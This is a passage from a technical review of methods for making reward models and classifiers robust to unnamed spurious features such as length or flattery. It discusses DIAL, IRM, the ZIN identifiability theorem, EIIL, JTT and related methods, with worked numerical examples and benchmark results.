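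The identity of the model that wrote each response may be more promising. Suppose that model B often opens with a certain phrase, and that B usually beats model A but loses to model C. The phrase then predicts a win when B is compared with A and a loss when B is compared with C. If most of the data compare A with B, plain training would reward the phrase. An invariance method could in principle detect the reversal without anyone noticing the phrase. This would not work for a habit that all three models share.

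Prompt sources and dates are harder to interpret because the standard for a good response may change with them. For example, new instructions to annotators would make dates informative but might also change which response is correct.

### DIAL and the odd-one-out test

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models across recorded domains. Their method, DIAL, uses preference labels from one domain (the source) and unlabelled responses from another (the target). It adds two small heads to a language model. The reward head produces the score. The critic head takes the language model's embeddings (its internal features) and is trained to give higher numbers to source text than to target text. With a limit on how steeply the critic's output can change, the largest average gap it can produce between source and target is the Wasserstein distance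 W between the two sets of embeddings.

The critic learns to widen this gap, while the language model learns embeddings that narrow it. The language model and reward head together minimize the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the source preference pairs plus λ · W, where λ sets the strength of the alignment.

DIAL assumes that whatever makes a response good is common to both domains. Wu and Choudhury prove that

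ε_T ≤ ε_S + (K/2) · W₁,

where ε_S and ε_T are the average probabilities that the reward model gives to the wrong choice in the source and target, K limits how quickly its score can change with the input, and W₁ is the distance between the two distributions of prompts and responses. Training cannot change that last distance, because the texts are fixed. It changes the distance between embeddings, which can fall to zero even if good target responses end up next to bad source responses. The bound therefore does not guarantee that alignment transfers the right preferences.

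With a small language model, Gemma-2b, the alignment raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the source was English Reddit posts and the target was the same kind of posts in Korean, Thai or Chinese. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3% when the source was formal rewrites of Reddit posts and the target was the originals, and from 84.5% to 92.0% when only ten examples from a safety dataset had labels. These are favorable cases for the assumption because a translation or a formal rewrite mostly preserves which answer is better, and the ten examples came from the same dataset as the target. On a harder transfer, from fragments of student arguments to whole essays, DIAL's rank correlation with human scores was 0.556, above source-only training (0.508) but slightly below another baseline (0.562).

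Wu and Choudhury also built a test with a known shortcut. Each example lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the correct answer is the odd one out. If every source list contains four fruits, a reward model can succeed by favoring whatever is not a fruit. On lists of four vegetables and one other food, that rule would score about 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it rejects the correct answer whenever the odd item is a fruit.

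Training on the source alone gave an average accuracy of 31.8% over 20 pairs of categories, and DIAL gave 55.9%. Wu and Choudhury describe the source-only models as often close to random. That is fair for many pairs, since accuracy was below 30% in 12 of them. But accuracy reached 71% when the source was vegetables and the target was fruits, so some of these models must have learned part of the real task. DIAL improved accuracy for every pair without anyone having to specify the shortcut. However, it used unlabelled lists from the target category, in which "not a fruit" no longer singles out one item. A developer who has not thought of a shortcut may not have data on which that shortcut fails.

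Even with such data, DIAL may keep the shortcut. Wu and Choudhury give the example of source data with fruits and one vegetable, and target data with vegetables and one fruit. A network could align the source and target embeddings and still reward "not a fruit". They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

One of their experiments used the policy's own responses as the target. After each round of reinforcement learning, they sampled new responses from the policy and aligned the reward model's embeddings with them. The policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. It learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

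This alignment could, in principle, remove an unnamed shortcut. If the policy starts to overuse a phrase, the phrase distinguishes its responses from the original data, so the alignment pushes the reward model to ignore it. But a real improvement in quality would also distinguish the new responses, and the alignment has no labels to separate improvements from shortcuts. The experiment measured only whether the policy correctly answered or refused, so it does not show which effect would dominate in open-ended work.

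### Treating each expert as an environment

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied IRM's penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of expert behavior. They treated each expert as an environment and assumed that all the experts pursue the same true goal and differ only in personal preferences, such as the route they take to it. A reward function that explains every expert's behavior should then capture the goal and ignore the preferences.

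In the simplest version of their method, the penalty for each expert is the squared distance between the average features of that expert's behavior and the average features that the learned reward predicts. This penalty applies to each expert separately, whereas an expert with few demonstrations has little influence on a pooled average. Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the method on a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and most demonstrations followed one route. Pooled training partly failed to recover a useful reward, but training with the penalty produced a reward function that reflected all three routes.

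They then learned rewards for five simulated robots and used them to train new policies after changing physical properties such as the robots' mass. Across different changes in mass, the penalty improved performance on three robots and did not reduce it on the other two. However, they reported results for the penalty strengths that worked best on each robot, which resembles DomainBed's test-domain selection and probably makes the method look better than it is. They also created the differences between experts artificially, by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies.

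Human annotators would fit this scheme if they shared one idea of quality and differed only in their quirks. DIAL needs no labels in the target domain, but good responses there must resemble good responses in the source domain. Ovinnikov and colleagues' method needs demonstrations from every expert, and the differences between experts must be irrelevant to the goal. The Amazon reviewers are a reason to doubt that such differences would be irrelevant among annotators.

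### A shortcut that every domain shares

Suppose flattery has no bearing on quality, but each annotator chooses the more flattering of two responses 60% of the time. The flattery bonus that best predicts their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, for every annotator. IRM penalizes a score only if rescaling it would improve predictions in some domain, and no rescaling would help here, so the penalty is zero. If flattery is also equally common in every annotator's pairs, there is no difference for CORAL and DIAL to remove. Group DRO doesn't shift weight between annotators whose losses are equal, so it behaves like plain training.

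Adding annotators would not help if they had the same bias. Data from a thousand of them would only measure flattery's 60% win rate more precisely. An invariance penalty could even do worse than plain training. If annotators apply different standards of accuracy or detail but respond to flattery in the same way, flattery is the more stable predictor, and the penalty would favor it over the qualities that matter.

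In a milder example from Colored MNIST, the shortcut varies in strength but not in direction. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* added a training domain in which color usually agreed with the label, though less often than in the others. Accuracy on the reversed domain stayed far below the median, whereas adding a second reversed domain had greatly narrowed that gap.

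Preference data is likely to contain shared shortcuts because annotators often follow the same instructions, use the same interface and have too little time to check facts. If a single AI model provides all the labels, there is no variation between annotators.

A developer could create some variation deliberately. For example, one group of annotators could judge responses quickly while another had an hour and the means to check each claim. Many shortcuts that work on hurried readers would work less well on the second group, including some that nobody had listed. But the comparison would not reveal a shortcut such as flattery if careful readers enjoy it just as much.

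## The proof that unlabelled data cannot reveal which feature is invariant

IRM, group DRO and DIAL all need to know which domain each example came from. Many preference datasets record little that could serve as a domain, so researchers have looked for algorithms that divide the data into environments by themselves. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no algorithm can do this reliably from the examples alone. "Unlabelled" here means that only the environment labels are missing. Each example still has its correct answer, and each preference pair still records which response won.

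### Two histories behind the same 10,000 pairs

The proof starts from an example with two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary label Y. In preference data, X₁ could be which of two responses is more correct, X₂ which is longer, and Y which the annotator preferred. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs from two equal batches but no longer knows which batch each pair came from.

If correctness is the invariant feature, annotators chose the more correct response 75% of the time in both batches, but chose the longer one 80% of the time in batch 1 and 90% in batch 2, perhaps because they had less time. If length is the invariant feature, they chose the longer response 85% of the time in both batches, and the more correct one 80% of the time in batch 1 and 70% in batch 2.

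In the example, once the winner is known, whether it is more correct is independent of whether it is longer, so the shares multiply. If correctness is invariant, the winner is both more correct and longer in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 of batch 1 and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 of batch 2, which averages 0.6375. If length is invariant, the products are 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680 and 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, which also average 0.6375. The other three rows match too.

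| The preferred response is | Correctness invariant (batch 1, batch 2) | Length invariant (batch 1, batch 2) | Pooled, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More correct and longer | 0.600, 0.675 | 0.680, 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| More correct but shorter | 0.150, 0.075 | 0.120, 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Less correct but longer | 0.200, 0.225 | 0.170, 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Less correct and shorter | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.030, 0.045 | 0.0375 |

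The developer sees only the last column. A million pairs would give more precise estimates of the same four numbers, but would not help the developer tell the two histories apart. The numbers also fit a third possibility, in which the batches did not differ and both features are stable.

Plain training on the pooled pairs gives the more correct response a bonus of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points, and the longer response a bonus of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73 points, so the reward model picks the longer response when the two features conflict. Suppose that in a new batch the spurious feature agrees with the annotators only 10% of the time. If length was spurious, this reward model ranks 10% of the new pairs correctly, and if correctness was spurious, it ranks 85% correctly. A reward model that used only correctness would rank 75% correctly in the first case and 10% in the second. The pooled data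 give no reason to choose either reward model over the other.

The batch labels would show which feature is invariant, because only that feature has the same bonus in both batches, as shape did in Colored MNIST. If length is invariant, its bonus stays at 1.73 while the bonus for correctness falls from 1.39 to 0.85. But an invariant feature is not necessarily desirable. In the second history, a perfect invariance method would reward length regardless of what the developer wanted.

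### Theorem 1

Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. Their Theorem 1 starts from a pooled distribution of inputs and labels, produced by invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s. It states that another process produces exactly the same distribution with a different set of invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

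With one feature of each kind, the proof exchanges their roles. By the rules of probability,

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

This holds for any three variables, and the right-hand side gives a way to generate data. We first draw the spurious feature at its observed frequency, then the label given that feature, then the old invariant feature given both. Each of the last two draws needs only a random number between 0 and 1 and the right conditional distribution. For the preference pairs, we would choose at random which response is longer, let it win with probability 0.85, and then make the winner the more correct response with probability 0.75. The resulting pairs have the same four shares as before, but length is now the direct cause of the label. If there are several invariant features, swapping one of them with the spurious feature is enough.

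The proof reconstructs only the pooled data. It does not show how the data would divide into environments in which the newly spurious feature varies, so the example with two batches is a useful complement.

The argument does not depend on the network, the training method or the amount of data. Lin and colleagues compare the problem to inferring causes from correlations. An algorithm without environment labels may still find the invariant feature if it happens to favor the right kind of feature. But its user could not confirm this from the training data, because the same data could have come from a process for which the algorithm's answer is wrong.

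### Exchanging color and shape

Colored MNIST has the same numbers as the first history, with digit shape in place of correctness and color in place of length. Lin and colleagues built a reversed version in which color agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In each version's test set, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

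The experiment compared IRM, which received the domain labels, with three methods that did not. EIIL estimates the environments from a biased model's mistakes, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Domain labels | Original (shape invariant) | Reversed (color invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
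| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

The reversed version suggests that EIIL favors shape whether or not shape is the invariant feature. That would explain why it succeeds without domain labels on the original version, where it scores slightly above IRM. ERM and LfF favor color, so they fail on the original. Training accuracy fits this explanation. It barely differed between the two versions for ERM (86.4% and 86.3%) and LfF (76.7% and 76.6%), and differed little for EIIL (72.5% and 74.0%). IRM scored 71.4% and 84.9%, because the domain labels led it to a different feature in each version.

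This proof is a good reason to distrust evidence from a single benchmark with a known shortcut. If researchers show that a method stops a reward model from relying on length, they should also test it on preferences for which length matters. A method that fails that test may only have a built-in bias against long responses.

### An extra variable that restores the answer

Lin and colleagues' remedy is an auxiliary variable Z, such as a date or a location, recorded with each example. Z need not be a correct environment label. A function ρ learns to sort the examples into K groups according to Z, and the training objective is

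R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ].

Here Φ selects features, ω is a classifier that all groups share, and R is its average loss. R_k is the part of that loss from group k, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to group k alone. The bracket measures how much a group would gain from its own classifier. Training minimises the total over Φ and ω and maximises it over ρ, so it searches for the grouping in which the selected features are least stable.

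Suppose the developer in the example recovers the batch numbers and uses them as Z. Without the penalty, a reward model that uses both features has the lowest loss, 0.35, in both histories. With λ at 30, the totals are as follows.

| Features used | Correctness invariant | Length invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Length only | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The invariant feature now has the lowest total in each column. The penalty has to be this strong because the instability is slight. In the first history, using separate classifiers for the two batches would lower the loss from length by only 0.01.

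Two conditions on Z make the method work. Write H(Y | A) for the lowest average loss that any classifier can achieve when it knows A. Then:

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every grouping ρ. Once the invariant features are known, Z adds no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature X_s, some grouping ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) larger than a positive constant. Each spurious feature is unstable in at least one grouping.

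Lin and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient and, under slightly different background assumptions, necessary. If Z carries its own information about the label, the method discards some invariant features. It also keeps any spurious feature that is stable in every grouping, such as flattery when every annotator favours it.

The proofs assume that the features are already separated and that the method only has to select among them. Lin and colleagues extend the result to linear mixtures of features, given enough environments, but have no guarantee for general nonlinear networks. The guarantee does not cover reward models, because they have to extract features such as correctness and length from text.

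The conditions also explain why an algorithm cannot make Z from the examples themselves. If it could sort pairs by any rule based on their features and label, it could put every pair that the more correct response won in one group and the remaining pairs in another. Correctness would then always predict the winner in the first group and never in the second, so it would look like the least stable feature.

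Lin and colleagues advise choosing a Z that is linked to the label only through the invariant features, which rules out anything that directly affects the label. Annotator identity may fail this test. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Their expertise affects both the prompts and the preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating preferences separately for each kind of user, which works only if each kind has rated a wide enough range of responses.

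An experiment with photographs of faces comes closest to the problem of unnamed features. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, in data where smiling was correlated with gender. Lin and colleagues gave their method no gender labels, only other annotations such as youth, eyeglasses and blond hair. With one annotation, its worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received gender labels, scored 75.0%. The improvement is encouraging, although some of the annotations, such as blond hair, were probably good substitutes for gender.

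In another test, the method predicted land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere. It scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from climate to its direct effect on land cover, which violates the first condition. Apparently a Z that violates this condition can still help. EIIL scored 64.8% without any extra variable, so its built-in assumption seems to have suited these data.

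### Generating environments that nobody recorded

A developer who has too few environments could try to generate more. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies this idea for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. One part of each graph has a stable relation to the label and another part is spurious. Some methods estimate which part is which, then create new graphs by attaching each supposedly invariant part, with its label, to spurious parts from other graphs.

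The new graphs break the shortcut if the estimate is right, but they break the invariant relation if it is backwards. In one example, the invariant part disagrees with the label in 25% of graphs, while the spurious part disagrees in 10% in one environment and 20% in another. A method that confuses the two parts generates graphs in which the invariant part disagrees 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the spurious part disagrees 15% of the time. This confusion is most likely when the shortcut is the stronger predictor, which is also when a developer most needs help.

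The experiments give little sign that generated environments help. The researchers built three-class datasets and set how strongly each part was tied to the label. With strengths of 0.8 for the invariant part and 0.6 for the spurious part, GREA, a method that recombines graphs in this way, scored 82.9% and plain training scored 77.3%. But plain training with GREA's type of network scored 83.8%, so the gain came from the network. With strengths of 0.7 for the invariant part and 0.9 for the spurious part, GREA scored 39.0% and plain training with that network scored 38.3%, both close to the 33% expected from guessing.

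Chen and colleagues propose two minimal conditions for learning without environment labels. First, every spurious part must vary between the underlying environments while the invariant part stays stable. Second, either the spurious or the invariant part must be the stronger predictor in every environment. They argue that the second condition resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but it does not seem to. Length is the stronger predictor in every batch of both histories above, so both histories meet the conditions and still produce the same pooled data. To tell which feature is invariant, one would also have to know whether the stronger predictor is the spurious one.

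Their own method, GALA, scored 72.5% on the dataset with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, a large improvement. Its guarantee also assumes that a helper network's right and wrong answers separate the graphs by their spurious parts.

### How many environments IRM needs

Environment labels remove the obstacle in Theorem 1, but a few environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyzed a model with unlimited data from each environment in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). The features follow normal distributions whose averages depend on the label. These averages are the same in every environment for the invariant features, but change with the environment for the d spurious features. If the input is a linear mixture of all the features, the best solution to IRM's objective uses only the invariant ones if and only if there are more than d environments.

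This is because unstable shortcuts can add up to a stable one. Suppose a reward model can detect two shortcuts, length and bullet points, each scaled to have a variance of 1. In batch 1, the preferred response leads by an average of 1 in length and 2 in bullet points. In batch 2, it leads by 2 in length and 1 in bullet points. Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both batches, so IRM does not penalize it. If a third batch had an average lead of 1 in each, the sum would average 2 there and no longer be stable, and no other combination of the two shortcuts would be stable across all three batches. Each batch, or environment, adds one equation that a stable combination must satisfy, and with d shortcuts there are d weights that can be adjusted to satisfy them.

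Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, with too few environments, a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the ideal invariant predictor, so IRM may select the spurious one. In the example with two batches, the sum of the shortcuts leads by about 2.1 of its standard deviations. If correctness led by only one of its own standard deviations, the sum would predict preferences better than correctness would.

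A developer who wants protection from unnamed shortcuts cannot check whether they have enough environments, because the number needed depends on how many shortcuts there are.

Some other methods need far fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm for which the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d. Going from a thousand shortcuts to a million would roughly double that number, whereas IRM would need a thousand times as many environments. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it keeps the largest set of feature combinations that, given the label, vary together in the same way in every environment. It then repeats the selection on the next group with only the surviving combinations. A combination of shortcuts that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match again in the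 next. But the proof assumes that the variation of the spurious features contains fresh randomness in every environment, so a shortcut that behaves identically everywhere would still survive.

These results all concern linear models. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that relies on invariant features near the training environments and on all features everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on an exponentially small share of the training data, so IRM's penalty on it is close to zero. In an environment moderately far from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by plain training on almost every input. If the shortcuts' relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

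The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but training might never produce it. The result is still worrying for reward models, because optimizing a policy moves its responses away from the training data, and on those responses this predictor would rely on shortcuts again.

IRM can also discard too much, as in the earlier case of annotators who disagree about detail. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) considers a label equal to x₁ + c·x₂ plus noise, where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both features cause the label, but IRM keeps only x₁. Applying IRM separately to environments that share the same c would preserve x₂. But this requires knowing which environments belong together, because the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of environments.

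### What comparisons leave undetermined

Theorem 1 addresses a different problem from the known result that many reward functions fit the same preference data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons, assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward. If annotators compare every possible response to a prompt, the only thing left undetermined is a constant added to all the scores for that prompt, which is harmless. Annotators' random errors help, because how often one response beats another shows how much better it is, while perfectly consistent choices would show only the order.

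The comparisons do not constrain the learned reward in situations that never occur in the data. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a learned reward can be almost arbitrary in a new setting where the same actions have different consequences. That theorem applies to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, so it is more relevant to robots and agents than to single responses.

In the example with 10,000 pairs, the pooled data determine the reward model's scores, because no other bonuses fit as well as 1.10 and 1.73. But we can't tell from the data which bonus will still be right in the next batch. Better coverage would not remove this uncertainty, because the data already include all four combinations of correctness and length.

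*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops Skalse and colleagues' assumption about annotators and lets choices depend on the true reward, how much attention the annotator gives and a default leaning. For any candidate reward, some set of default leanings reproduces the observed choices exactly. In the example, annotators choose the longer response 65% of the time when correctness and length conflict. They may value length, or they may not have checked the facts. A larger network, a prior over rewards or more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

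Other kinds of labels can supply some of the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that learn both an average score for each response and how much people's opinions of it vary. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine both. Judging each response against two fixed thresholds sets the scale of the scores and so determines both, but if the judges are impressed by length, the new labels will favour length too.

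### Knowledge from outside the pairs

Theorem 1 limits what a learner can infer from inputs and labels, but a reward model also starts with features from a pretrained language model, which may make correctness easier to learn than length. In the example, the reward model could learn to rely on correctness without batch labels. But it would also rely on correctness if length were the invariant feature, much as EIIL relied on shape in both versions of Colored MNIST.

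That may be acceptable. The theorem does not show which history is more likely, but a developer can reasonably believe that correctness matters more than length for most prompts. If so, a network biased towards correctness over length would usually be right. However, the developer cannot use the pairs to confirm that the network has this bias.

Developers can also intervene, for example by editing a response so that only its length changes and asking annotators to compare the two versions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advocate targeted interventions of this kind because features in ordinary text are often strongly correlated. They prove that differences in reward are identifiable if the data contain every combination of the relevant features and no unrecorded factor affects both what people see and what they prefer. Edits can supply the missing combinations. Comparing the edited versions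 might show, for instance, that annotators had been choosing longer responses because those responses contained worked examples.

Edits are less useful if annotators like length for its own sake. In Colored MNIST, the label determined the color, so recoloring a digit would not change the correct answer. But an annotator sees both responses before choosing, and length may affect the choice. If it does, edited pairs would measure the bias accurately, and a reward model trained on them would learn it. Someone also has to decide which features to edit. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that robots ask people about features that earlier teaching left unclear, but it assumes a set of candidate features to ask about.

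A rule can sometimes replace both the annotator and the list. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method that pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as worse. A polished style or a long answer is then no longer enough to win, and nobody had to name either feature. The method's guarantee holds only if the assumed causal diagram is right and a response to another prompt really is worse. The method would probably not correct for agreement with the user, since whether a response agrees depends on the prompt.

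People can also say which features should count. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people teaching simulated robots gave reasons for their choices. As the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, the baseline methods improved only slightly before levelling off, which the researchers attribute to stronger reliance on spurious features. The method that used the reasons kept improving. It learned from the reasons which features to keep, so its success depended on people giving the right reasons.

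## Guessing the missing groups from a biased model's mistakes

A developer can sometimes use a trained model's mistakes in place of missing environment labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 pooled pairs, plain training produces a reward model that always picks the longer response, so it misranks exactly the 1,500 pairs in which the shorter response won. The more correct response won 75% of the time both in those pairs and in the other 8,500, where the longer response always won. If the developer treats the two sets as environments, correctness predicts the winner equally well in both and length does not, so an invariance method would keep correctness.

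Several methods use this idea. They train a model that is likely to take the shortcut, treat the examples it gets wrong as the group where the shortcut fails, and then train another model to do well on both groups. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the methods add the assumption that the biased model relies on the shortcut, and the data cannot confirm that assumption. If length were the invariant feature, the same 1,500 mistakes would lead the developer to discard it, much as EIIL discarded color on the reversed Colored MNIST.

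### EIIL step by step

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using an invariance method such as IRM, or group DRO.

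In step 2, the quantity to maximize for environment e is the size of

∂/∂w [ (1/N) Σ_i q_i(e) · ℓ(w·Φ(x_i), y_i) ] at w = 1,

where Φ is the reference model, ℓ is the loss, N is the number of examples and q_i(e) is the probability that example i belongs to e. IRM holds the environments fixed and changes the network to shrink this derivative. EIIL holds the network fixed and changes the environments to enlarge it.

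This tends to separate the reference model's mistakes from its successes. Suppose the reference model uses only length and scores the longer response 1.73 points higher. If w increased slightly, the loss would fall at a rate of 0.26 on each correctly ranked pair and rise at a rate of 1.47 on each misranked pair. Over all 10,000 pairs these changes cancel, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is largest when one environment contains all the correctly ranked pairs and the other contains all the misranked pairs.

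Creager and colleagues prove a matching result for binary features. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the examples by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance the most. In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the digits in the two training domains, but for 100% and 0% in the ideal inferred environments. This larger contrast may be why EIIL scored 68.4% there, compared with 65.5% for IRM, which used the true domain labels.

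They also tested EIIL on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, and only 56 appear on land. ERM classified 60.3% of the worst group correctly, EIIL 78.7%, and group DRO, which was given the true group labels, 84.6%. EIIL worked better here when they stopped training the reference model early, and they suspect this is because ERM learns the background first.

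EIIL can also make a good model worse. The researchers varied the share of randomly flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape predicted the training labels better than color did, so ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model built to use only color. A developer who doesn't know whether a reward model relies on a shortcut therefore can't tell whether EIIL would help or hurt.

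### Learning from failure and Just Train Twice

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased network minimizes (1 − p^q)/q instead of the usual −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient for each example by p^q. With q at 0.7, an example to which the network gives a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its gradient, but one at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it finds easy. The debiased network gives each example the weight

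L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the biased and debiased networks' losses on that example.

The method assumes that networks learn harmful shortcuts first, and Nam and colleagues tested this on colored digits. In the training data, 99% of the digits had the color matched to that digit. A network trained to recognize the digits scored 50% on a test set with no link between digit and color, compared with 96% for a network trained without the link. When the researchers made color the target and the digit the potential shortcut, the network scored almost 100% with or without the link in training. They concluded that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. When 99.5% of the training digits had the matching color, learning from failure raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, while group DRO, which used color labels, reached 59.7%.

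Their conclusion may not hold for preference data. The digit labels were reliable, so once a network had learned the shapes, color could do little to improve its predictions. Annotators' choices are noisier, and a reward model measures quality imperfectly, so even a shortcut that is hard to learn can improve its predictions late in training. A method that looks for what a network learns first could miss that shortcut.

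*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler method. It trains a network with ERM for a limited time, lists the training examples that network misclassifies, and trains a new network on data that repeats each listed example several times. The method relies on the first network fitting the examples that follow the shortcut before the others. If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave the list empty.

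On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is rare among men, JTT raised worst-group accuracy at recognizing blond hair from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Across four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

### Mistakes with other causes

Most of the examples that JTT repeats do not come from the worst-performing group, which it is meant to help. Liu and colleagues found that this group supplied 19.1% of the repeated examples on Waterbirds and 2.2% on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both figures are higher than the group's share of the training data, which was only about 1% in each case.

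Some examples were on the list because their label was rare. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common on the list as in the training data, even though their background points to the right answer. Removing them from the list lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of its gain came from rebalancing the labels, which is not possible with preference pairs.

Mislabelled examples are a more serious problem. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also tend to learn randomly labelled examples late, so a high loss does not show that a shortcut has failed. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, and annotators choose the wrong response by accident in 10% of all pairs. A reward model that uses only length would disagree with the annotators on 14% of pairs. In 4.5% of pairs, the better response was shorter and the annotator correctly chose it.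 In the other 9.5%, the better response was longer and the annotator made a mistake. About two-thirds of the disagreements would be labelling errors. If JTT repeated all the pairs in that 14% ten times, the new reward model would fit its data best by always preferring the shorter response, even where the longer one is better.

The weights in learning from failure are less vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. If both networks have a high loss on such a pair, its weight is about one half, the same as for a pair that both find equally easy. But this protection ends if the debiased network memorizes the wrong label, because the weight then approaches one.

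Other mistakes occur because a pair is hard to judge, for example when only a long calculation would show which answer is right. A list of every mistake could contain many such pairs, so a developer might do better to use only the confident mistakes. In Singhal and colleagues' reward models, those mistakes mostly favored the longer answer.

### Tuning with and without group labels

All these methods have settings to choose, such as how long to train the biased model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues chose them by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels. On Waterbirds, 119 of these examples were enough. But labeling even those requires knowing that the background is the shortcut.

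Two papers tested ways to avoid this. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, propose EVaLS, which retrains only a network's last layer, using equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. It then uses EIIL to divide the validation data and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy in the inferred environment where the model does worst. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, propose CoBalT, which finds recurring image regions such as trees or water and samples the rare ones more often. They also report results for XRM, which infers both training and validation groups from prediction errors.

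The table combines these papers' results with those of Liu and colleagues. It gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, labels for tuning | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 72.6 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Learning from failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| EVaLS | 88.4 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
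| XRM | 86.1 | not reported | 89.8 | not reported |
| CoBalT | 89.0 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 88.0 |

Without group labels, learning from failure did much worse than ERM on both datasets, and JTT did no better than ERM on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. The newer methods lose little or no performance without the labels, so they largely no longer depend on them on image benchmarks with one strong shortcut.

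One experiment by Ghaznavi and colleagues is closer to the problem of unnamed features. They built images with two shortcuts, color and whether part of the image showed a digit or a piece of clothing, and treated only the second as known. A model trained on data balanced for the known shortcut still relied on color. EVaLS without any labels did better, and it also beat the version that used labels for the known shortcut to choose its settings. Tuning on a named shortcut can evidently favor models that rely on an unnamed one.

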